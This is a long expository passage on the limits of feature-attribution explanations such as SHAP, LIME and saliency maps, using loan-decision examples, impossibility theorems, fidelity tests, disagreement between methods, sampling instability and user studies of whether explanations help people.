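- The method is complete, which is another name for efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone.

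SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the record.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling". The user's chance of being right about the least favourable rising model and the chance of being right about the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1. The user can reach that limit by tossing a coin or by always answering "rising".

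The proof generalizes the table to any model behaviour near the applicant. It constructs a model that behaves that way and depends on only one feature. Because the attribution method is complete and linear, that feature's attribution must equal the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. Changing the model far from the applicant changes the average but not the applicant's prediction, so the attribution can take any value. A model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can therefore get the same attribution, and a user relying on it has to give the same answer for both.

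This problem requires a numerical feature, some background data outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and a model family whose slope can vary, such as neural networks but not linear models. It comes from including distant records. The model's slope at the applicant's own record ignores those records and is always right about sufficiently small changes.

Because the least favourable models may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a simple family of models, the curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, explained at x = 1. If the background data are centred on zero and the average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these curves. This share depends heavily on the background data. With n = 2 and a single reference record at 0.87, close to the record being explained, the sign is wrong for only about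 1% of the curves. In experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP's performance was close to guessing on most datasets.

They propose changing the inputs and running the model again. For a model whose slope never exceeds 1, they consider a test that checks whether changes of 5% in a group of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 model calls, the test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. A typical SHAP explanation with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background records takes ten times as many calls. Checking the effect of one specific change takes a single call.

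### When attributions do describe the model

The Shapley values in the table correctly show that Model A puts this applicant 5 points below the average, but they contain no information about the risk at 20 or 40.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) showed that marginal Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model, measured from each curve's average, even when the features depend on each other. An analyst who plots many applicants' Shapley values for debt against their debt therefore gets the whole curve, including its slopes, while a single applicant's values give only one point on each feature's curve.

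They also showed how Shapley values divide interactions among features. Any model can be written as an average plus a part for each feature, a part for each pair, and so on. A feature's Shapley value is its own part, plus half of every pair part it belongs to, a third of every triple part, and so on. In the original loan example, the late payment's own part is 17.5 points. The pair part is +7.5 for an applicant who also has high debt and −7.5 for one with low debt, so the late payment's Shapley value is 21.25 or 13.75 points. In a plot for many applicants, such differences appear as vertical scatter, a useful sign that the model is not additive.

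Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley values, which list interactions among up to n features separately. With n = 2, the applicant with both problems gets 17.5 for late payment, 12.5 for debt and 7.5 for the pair. The list is complete if the model has no larger interactions, but with 30 features it has 465 entries. A random forest they trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features, so even a list of all pairs would have left much out.

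### What one explanation reveals about other cases

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked how much an explanation of the prediction for one applicant reveals about the model's other predictions. They consider someone who already knows the model's family and its prediction for that applicant. The explanation is informative if it lets this person rule out at least some patterns of predictions for a large enough random sample of other people.

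They proved that marginal SHAP values rule out nothing for decision trees with numerical features and unlimited depth. The same is true of additive models whose curves are such trees. The SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for records that match the applicant exactly on at least one feature. If nobody in the sample has exactly the same income or debt as the applicant, a deep enough tree can isolate narrow ranges around the applicant's income and debt and produce any given explanation without changing a prediction for anyone in the sample.

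SHAP values are informative for a tree of depth at most K, because it has at most 2ᴷ leaves and a sample of more than 2ᴷ people can use all of them, leaving none for the slices. That takes 33 people at depth 5 but over a billion at depth 30. A sum of 500 trees of depth 5 can be as complex as one tree of depth 2,500, so this guarantee means little for a typical boosted model. But the negative result doesn't show that explanations of boosted trees are worthless, because the trees' depth is limited and many applicants share the same answer to a yes/no question. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model, such as a limit on how fast its predictions can change.

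### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

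Take a lender who refuses only applicants with both a late payment and high debt. An applicant with a late payment and low debt is accepted. The low debt alone guarantees this, so the late payment is irrelevant. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, however, its Shapley value is +12.5 points towards refusal. (The low debt gets −37.5.)

In their main example, the irrelevant feature gets the largest value. A lending equivalent could be a check that flags an application if it arrives online and exactly one of three documents is missing. An application with all three documents is not flagged whether it arrives online or by post, so the channel is irrelevant to that result. If all combinations are equally common, the Shapley values for an online application with all three documents are 0.172 for the channel and −0.120 for each document. The channel gets a large value because online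 applications are flagged twice as often as the average application.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 records. The problem is less common when counted by record. It occurs in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature outranks all the others in about 0.16%. Most of these functions are also more erratic than anything a lender would use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this misranking exist for any number of features, but does not establish how common they are.

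The signs of the attributions could keep a reader from mistaking the channel for the reason the application passed, since in the example the channel pushes towards a flag and the documents push away from it. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the channel plays no role in either reaching or changing the decision. They also found irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones with the same sign, though in only about 1% of records.

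A defender of SHAP can also reject relevance as the standard. Relevance concerns what guarantees this decision, while a Shapley value measures how far each fact moves the average prediction as the facts become known. Learning that an application came online does make a flag more likely when the documents are not yet known. I think this is a fair defence of the Shapley value, but not of the common practice of presenting the feature with the largest value as the reason for the decision.

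The objection is also strongest for yes/no decisions. In the loan table, changing either feature always changes the risk score, so both are relevant to the score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends relevance to numerical predictions by treating sufficiently similar outputs as the same, so the result depends on the similarity threshold.

A simple repair keeps Shapley's formula but sets v to 1 for coalitions that guarantee the decision and 0 for all others. The channel then gets zero and each document gets a third. However, *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which discusses alternative measures of this kind, points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. A measure that reliably separates relevant from irrelevant features therefore cannot be computed quickly for all such classifiers.

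### Causal and contrastive questions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values do not suit the purposes people use them for. Making them suitable requires further assumptions, often causal ones.

Whether paying off the debt would make the applicant less likely to default is a causal question. Rerunning the loan model with low debt lowers the predicted risk from 70% to 30%, but this shows only how debt affects the model's output. If unsteady income causes both the debt and the defaults, paying off the debt with borrowed money may not change the applicant's risk of default. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations, and that interpreting them causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

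Someone might ask a contrastive question, such as why the lender refused this applicant instead of accepting them. The answer depends on the cut-off. The applicant's risk would fall to 20% without the late payment and to 30% without the high debt. If the lender accepts risks up to 35%, removing either problem would be enough. If the cut-off is 25%, only removing the late payment would be enough. The Shapley values of the risk score are 21.25 and 16.25 in both cases, because they compare the applicant with the average, not with the cut-off. Using an accepted applicant as the reference record would make the comparison more relevant.

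Kumar and colleagues also show that the values depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the lender's table contains the debt field twice, under different names. The predictions stay the same, but with conditional values the late payment's share rises from 21.25 to 22.5 points, while the debt field's share falls from 16.25 to 15, split equally between the two copies. An auditor who includes a close proxy for a protected characteristic can therefore get different figures from one who leaves it out.

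Shapley values can be defended on the narrower ground that they divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among a given list of inputs, exactly and by stated rules. Kumar and colleagues accept their use in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation, and an additive model is one such setting.

### Rankings of correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof, which was checked with the Lean proof assistant, assumes only the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models rely on different features. For example, when late payments and high debt always occur together, a tree that uses only late payments and one that uses only debt fit equally well. A faithful ranking puts late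 payments first for one tree and debt first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it can't be faithful to both unless it leaves the two features unranked. Averaging attributions over many equally good models makes them more stable, but the result no longer describes the one model that a lender uses.

### Whether a decision was wrong

*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, November 2026), an article about credit refusals, reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that people cannot use popular explanation methods to determine whether a decision about them was wrong. The description fits *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026).

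They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The applicant may be someone who would have repaid. Or the true risk for people with the applicant's recorded features may be below the lender's cut-off, so that the lender has misapplied its own standard. They then ask what an applicant can prove by combining an explanation with a correct intuition about lending.

Suppose the lender refuses someone who owes 30,000, and a counterfactual explanation, which gives a similar record with a different decision, shows that the lender would accept the same person with a debt of 29,500. If both cases deserve the same decision, one decision is wrong, but it could be the acceptance. A LIME explanation is even weaker evidence. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval when it should not, then the predicted probability is wrong for the applicant or someone similar, but the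 error may be too small to change any decision. Anchors, which are rules that nearly always lead to the same decision, can at most show that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

The theorems cover these three methods but not SHAP, so the article's summary is somewhat too broad. The conclusion still applies to SHAP, for a simpler reason. A prediction's Shapley values are computed from the model and the background inputs, so they would not change if the true risks were different but the model and inputs stayed the same. The explanation therefore cannot by itself show that the model is wrong, though an applicant who notices something odd in it still has a reason to ask for a review.

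Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

- The lender's data about the applicant are wrong, and the model would decide differently with the correct data. To find this out, the applicant needs to see the data and to test corrected values.
- There is evidence that the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a new job.
- Other models from the same training process, equally well supported by the data, disagree about the applicant. If 70 of 100 such models refuse and 30 accept, a randomly chosen one has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because at least 30 are wrong whichever answer is right.

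The third kind is weaker than it sounds, because the 30% is the chance that a randomly chosen model gets this case wrong, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 refusing models are right. The disagreement does show that the decision depended partly on arbitrary choices in training.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds that a single counterfactual often gives people too little to contest a decision. It recommends letting them query the model several times, with background information and help from a case worker.

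### Which questions need a direct test

The table assumes exact marginal Shapley values. With estimates, differences have to be larger than the sampling error to count.

| Question | Are attributions enough? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How do the inputs share the gap between this prediction and the average? | Yes | Shapley values, reported with the value function and background data |
| Does the model use this input at all? | Only to prove that it does | Any non-zero value is proof, but a zero for one applicant is not proof of the opposite |
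| Does this feature interact with others? | Only to prove that it does | Compare applicants with the same value of the feature; different Shapley values prove an interaction |
| What is the shape of a feature's effect? | If the model is additive | Plot the values for many applicants |
| Would the score change if this field changed? | No | Change the field and rerun the model |
| Would the decision be the same whatever this field contained? | No | Rerun the model with every possible entry |
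| Would paying off the debt make default less likely? | No | An experiment, or causal assumptions that somebody can defend |
| Was the refusal wrong? | No | Check the applicant's data, look for evidence the model lacks, and compare equally good models |

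## Controlled tests: do explanations match the model?

Even when attributions can answer a question in principle, a particular explanation may be wrong. Researchers can't check it against the correct explanation, because nobody has one for a real black box. They can compute exact Shapley values for small problems and measure an estimator's error against them, but this doesn't show whether the exact values describe the model well.

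Researchers can test explanations without an answer key in several ways. They can generate data from a known formula, explain a model whose workings they can read, or try to rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation. They can also damage an explanation, or the model itself, and check whether the damage is detected.

### Known formulas and transparent models

With synthetic data, the researcher knows how the outcome was generated, but not necessarily how the fitted model works. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. The trees overfitted and used the features anyway. SHAP correctly showed this, but would have been judged wrong if its results had been compared with how the data were generated. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when someone shuffles a feature's values, rated every feature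 irrelevant on test data. This was also correct, because none of the features helped to predict new cases.

A transparent model avoids this problem because the correct explanation can be worked out from the model itself. For a linear formula, for example, anyone can calculate the correct Shapley values from the weights. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) cites an earlier study in which several popular measures of fidelity gave wrong scores even on transparent models. A method that explains a linear formula correctly may also fail on a model with many interactions, which is the kind people need explained.

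### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that works on any black box. If an explanation describes how the features drive the predictions, someone who has only the explanation should be able to work out roughly what the model will predict:

1. Compute the explanation on training records and turn it into one curve per feature, centred on zero.
2. For a new record, read off the height of each curve and add the heights to the average prediction.
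3. Compare the result with the black box's own prediction on held-out records, using R².

Only the constant is adjusted, so the fitting step cannot make up for a poor explanation. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are already curves. ALE adds up the model's changes over short stretches of a feature, using only the records within each stretch. SHAP gives numbers for single records, so Selbæk and Hammer plot each record's Shapley value against the feature's value and average within 20 bins. They do the same for LIME after multiplying its slopes by the record's distance from the average.

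In the loan example with independent features, partial dependence and SHAP give the same curves. The late-payment feature moves the prediction up or down by 17.5 points, and debt moves it by 12.5. The predictions rebuilt from these curves follow the additive formula 2.5 + 35L + 25D, with an R² of 0.89. Selbæk and Hammer prove that whenever features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of the model, and whatever it misses is interaction.

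Dependence changes this. Suppose that the two problems always occur together, that 20% of applicants have both, and that the model still uses the true formula:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Model | Rebuilt from partial dependence | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80% | 10 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Both | 20% | 70 | 55.6 | 70 |
| Late payment only | 0% | 30 | 39.6 | 45 |
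| High debt only | 0% | 20 | 29.6 | 35 |

Partial dependence averages the model's predictions over combinations that never occur, such as a late payment with low debt, which flattens its curves. SHAP's values add up to each applicant's prediction, and all late payers here are alike, so SHAP reproduces the prediction for every real applicant exactly. SHAP is less accurate than partial dependence on the two combinations that don't occur, but the test doesn't measure this because no held-out record has those combinations either.

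### What Selbæk and Hammer found

They ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs with four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines, which are another kind of smooth non-linear model. These are the averages for the real datasets:

| Method | R² against the model | R² after refitting | AUC for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
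| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

(The AUC column covers only the datasets with yes/no outcomes.)

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, it lost every time, though only by 0.005 on average. This fits the theorem, since SHAP can only add noise to an answer that partial dependence already gets right. Which method does better therefore depends on how strongly the features depend on each other.

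"Refitting" means scaling each curve by its own factor to match the model's predictions as closely as possible. In the loan table above, multiplying both partial dependence curves by 1.43 makes them match the model exactly. Refitting barely improved the match when features were independent, so a clear improvement is a sign that the features are dependent. On real data, refitting helps LIME the most because LIME's slopes are systematically too small.

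Selbæk and Hammer conclude that leaving the curves unfitted lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables, but that figure comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. On their own real data, refitting raised R² by only about 3% for SHAP but by about 15% for partial dependence, from 0.702 to 0.805. Even refitted SHAP curves miss about 18% of the variation in the models' predictions, because curves for single features cannot express interactions.

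Selbæk and Hammer also use the results to question Rudin's advice against explaining black boxes. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the data had 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895. They see this as favouring an accurate black box with explanations, since the explanations convey nearly as much as the additive model. But a lender satisfied with an additive explanation could use the additive model, which predicts slightly better than the rebuilt version and whose explanation is exact. The black boxes' advantage of 0.017 over the additive model comes largely from interactions, which the SHAP curves leave out. The comparison also omits an EBM with pair terms, which might have narrowed the gap.

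### What the rebuilding test does not measure

The test averages over many records, so it checks a feature's overall curve, not an individual applicant's explanation. Selbæk and Hammer tried both variants of TreeSHAP, whose scores differed by less than 0.001. Yet the two variants can rank features in opposite orders for the same applicant, so a good score doesn't show which value function a lender should use.

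Much of the score also doesn't depend on attributions. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black box's predictions in each bin of each feature and refitted those curves, without using any explanations. This reached an R² of 0.781, and SHAP did modestly better at 0.823.

An explanation can also score well but be useless to a reader, for example if it spreads its content over forty features. The averages may also overstate how well partial dependence performs, because Selbæk and Hammer dropped one dataset on which it reconstructed a support vector machine so badly that the failure dominated the results. They disclose this and admit that the failure was a real instance of the problem their theory predicts.

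They also warn against predicting for a new applicant by averaging the summed Shapley values of similar applicants. Each sum equals the model's prediction for that applicant minus the average prediction, so this method only copies the model's predictions for the similar applicants. It would get exactly the same score if the values for individual features were made up, as long as they had the same sum.

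### Quality measures that prefer a damaged explanation

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of explanation quality, usually because the definition sounds reasonable. Selbæk and Hammer tested six of them, including their own, by deliberately damaging explanations. They either added random noise to each curve or shuffled its heights so that they belonged to the wrong feature values. A good measure should rate the intact explanation as better nearly every time, while choosing at random would do so half the time.

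| Measure | What it checks | Prefers intact to noisy | Prefers intact to shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions predict the change in output when features are set to their averages | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Whether the curves reproduce the model | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the record changes slightly | 95.9% | 95.6% |
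| Infidelity | Whether attributions predict the response to small random changes | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features get most of the attribution | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Whether the attribution is concentrated rather than spread out | 33.3% | 28.3% |

(The noise here is as large as the curve's own variation.)

Infidelity works when noise is added to an explanation, but it usually gives a better score to a shuffled explanation than to the real one. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because the score depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated, so a bank that chose explanations by these two scores would tend to choose the worse ones.

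Max-sensitivity does well, but probably because both kinds of damage make the curves jagged. An explanation that stayed the same for every input would get a perfect score, however wrong it was. The test also favors the rebuilding method, which works with the curves that the test damages, but a measure that scores a shuffled explanation above an intact one is still not measuring fidelity.

### Scrambling the model

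Researchers can also damage the model and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for neural networks that classify images. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, marking the pixels that supposedly mattered. They designed two tests:

- In the parameter test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the map.
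- In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

If a map looks the same after either change, it cannot show what the network learned. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output, passed, as did GradCAM, which works with larger image regions. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals and produces sharper pictures, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

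After the model's top layers were randomized, Integrated Gradients' ranking of pixels by signed attribution was unrelated to the original ranking, but a person could still make out the bird in the attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at the maps is a poor way to judge them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The maps for the trained and random networks then match because both are reasonable, not because the method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.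 Gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the model in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but argue that the tests may be too weak to choose between methods that pass. They support this mainly with example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues distrusted, although here the right answer was known. Researchers still use the parameter test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test would reveal little about SHAP on a table of loans, because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction and so always depend on the model to some extent.

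### When explanation methods disagree

When the correct explanation is unknown, many analysts compare several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but hardly at all about the exact numbers.

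Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90) when both were applied to the same image regions, but two gradient methods applied to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing.

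However, methods can disagree even when all of them are correct. In the earlier linear example of an applicant with below-average debt, the gradient for debt is +0.5 and the Shapley value is −5, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict is informative only if the methods use the same output, value function and baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions, and shows that dependence between features can cause disagreements even without interactions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes similar shifts within a single method when the analyst changes the baseline.

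Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that the explanations match the model, because developers can adjust how much the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains neural networks so that different explanation methods agree about them.

A lender can avoid these conflicts by using only SHAP, but two SHAP explanations of the same decision can still differ because of sampling error, the choice of value function, or training a different but equally good model. More computation removes only the sampling error.

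### Sampling error

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations change when the model and the applicant stay the same. The study explained each prediction five times, using a different sample of 100 background records each time, a common choice in practice. In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence, and two runs of the same software gave top-three lists of reasons with no feature in common.

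The problem was worst for a neural network designed for tables on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The data have only ten features and the software had enough computation to evaluate every coalition, so the background sample alone could cause the disagreement. On two much smaller datasets, German credit and diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. The Shapley values barely changed in any of these tests. Rankings changed because several features had nearly equal values, so tiny errors were enough to swap them. Confident predictions did not reliably have more stable explanations.

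In the loan example, late payment has a larger exact Shapley value than debt for the applicant with both problems. With 100 random background records, about 6% of explanations would wrongly rank debt first. Using 400 records would reduce that to about 0.1%.

The remedy is slow. Explaining 9,000 applicants once, with 100 background records, took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. With 1,000 records, it would take about ten days at the same rate. Averages over many applicants are less sensitive to this problem because individual errors partly cancel. *φ-Table* (2025) found that the list of features with the largest average SHAP values was fairly stable across sample sizes.

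### The value function

Some analysts stabilize SHAP by replacing the training data with a few typical records chosen by K-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs but often moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. The K-means summary defines a new value function, so SHAP was consistently estimating a different set of Shapley values.

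More computation cannot fix this, just as it cannot reconcile marginal with conditional values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

Distribution shift raises the same issue because it changes the average applicant. In the recession example, where 90% of applicants have each problem, the average risk rises from 32.5% to 61.3%. The model still predicts 70% for an applicant with both problems, but with new applicants as background data, the value of the late payment falls from 21.25 to 4.85 and the value of debt from 16.25 to 3.85. A lender that keeps the old background data gets the old values, which compare the applicant with the earlier pool of applicants.

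*RelShap* (2026) makes the same point more generally. The choice of background data hardly matters when the data resemble the training data, but it can matter a lot when they don't. Neither Selbæk and Hammer nor Hwang and colleagues measured this effect, because their test records come from the same source as their training data. Until someone measures it, a lender should not take a change in SHAP values as a sign that the model has changed, or stable values as a sign that it still works.

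### Equally good models

Even exact Shapley values with a fixed value function can change when the lender retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrainings, each can rank as the main driver about half the time. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced such reversals to below 1% and reported truly interchangeable features as tied.

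Switching to another kind of model can change explanations even more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values for cases on which all five models made the same decision. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On the COMPAS data, SHAP attributed a high-risk label mainly to prior convictions for XGBoost, but mainly to age for logistic regression.

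These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Two models count as agreeing if both predict default, even if one predicts a 51% risk and the other 99%. Models with such different predictions should have different explanations. Logistic regression was also about three points less accurate than the trees. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees but KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the explanation software.

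Another result in the paper seems to contradict *The Attribution Impossibility*. When Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with different random seeds, the explanations were identical. This is probably because XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so changing the seed produced the same model. A lender who ran this test would get a perfect result, but it wouldn't show whether the explanations are stable. To see real variation, the lender would have to retrain on different samples of the data or turn on random sampling.

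Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they reran the explanation software. Retraining generally changed explanations more on the two small datasets, where limited data leave more room for different models, while rerunning the software changed them more on the two large ones. A lender with plenty of data should therefore enlarge the background sample first, and one with a thousand past loans should first check how much its explanations vary between models.

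*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends reporting how attributions vary across models, either as the standard deviation of each attribution or as the share of models in which a feature ranks among the top few. Thackshanaramana scores each case by the average rank correlation between all pairs of models' attributions. When the score of four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests sending low-scoring cases to a person instead of issuing any one model's explanation as the official reason. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, include consistency in a framework for judging credit models but do not measure how stable their own SHAP and LIME explanations are.

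## Experiments with people: do explanations help?

An explanation can get a high fidelity score without helping its reader understand the model. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and observe what they do. They usually measure whether people can predict the model's output, notice its mistakes, or make better decisions with its help. People who do well on one of these measures may do badly on another. For example, a loan officer could learn to predict a model's scores perfectly and still accept all its mistakes.

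### Predicting what the model will do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They surveyed 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in real estate. The education group saw models that predict which Portuguese students will fail, and the real estate group saw models that predict which houses in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram, and one black box, a random forest with or without a SHAP chart. Participants predicted each model's output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

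The interpretable models had no reliable advantage on either task. On the first, the p-value was 0.30 in both surveys, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. These are the results of the second task in the education survey:

| Model shown | People | Named the right feature | Found the system confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with formula | 77 | 94% | 53% |
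| Decision tree with diagram | 83 | 78% | 27% |
| Random forest without SHAP | 69 | 87% | 20% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 96% | 38% |

(The last column counts people who scored at least 4 on a five-point confusion scale.)

In the housing survey, 75 of the 88 people who saw SHAP charts named the same feature, but answers from those who saw the tree were divided almost evenly among three features. Bell and colleagues think people just picked a feature from the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions explained which features mattered.

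The black boxes were no harder to understand than the readable models. This result challenges both sides of the dispute about the trade-off, since Breiman and the DARPA chart suggest that black boxes are harder to understand, and Rudin would expect the same. But the black boxes in this study were not fully opaque, because every participant, including those without SHAP, saw an overview of how important each feature was to the model. This overview helps with the second task in particular. Bell and colleagues also define explainability as understanding what a model does, whereas Rudin's main concern is whether people can check how the model works.

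They add that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. In the housing data, however, XGBoost had the accuracy advantage, and participants never saw it. Among the quarter of houses that XGBoost ranked highest, 85% were expensive. The figure was 78% for both the decision tree and the random forest used in the survey.

Showing people a model's weights does help when there are very few of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

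In the first experiment, people shown the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Those shown the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those shown no formula. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that over half of people shown a linear formula were confused. EBMs may have the same problem, since thirty curves are much more to take in than eight weights.

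### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people catch the model's errors. Its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used lower prices.

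In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It reappeared in the fourth, except among people who had read a message saying the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A readable formula may therefore be more useful to someone who inspects the model before it is used than to someone who glances at it during each decision.

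But even specialists often miss problems during such an inspection. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company an income model with six kinds of problem, most of them planted in the data. Six participants used a GAM from the InterpretML software, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. On average, they found 2.5 of the six. Ten realized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked about this directly. Only four questioned a spike in predicted income at age 38, which came from replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. One participant noticed the spike, did not know the reason, and decided that it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it".

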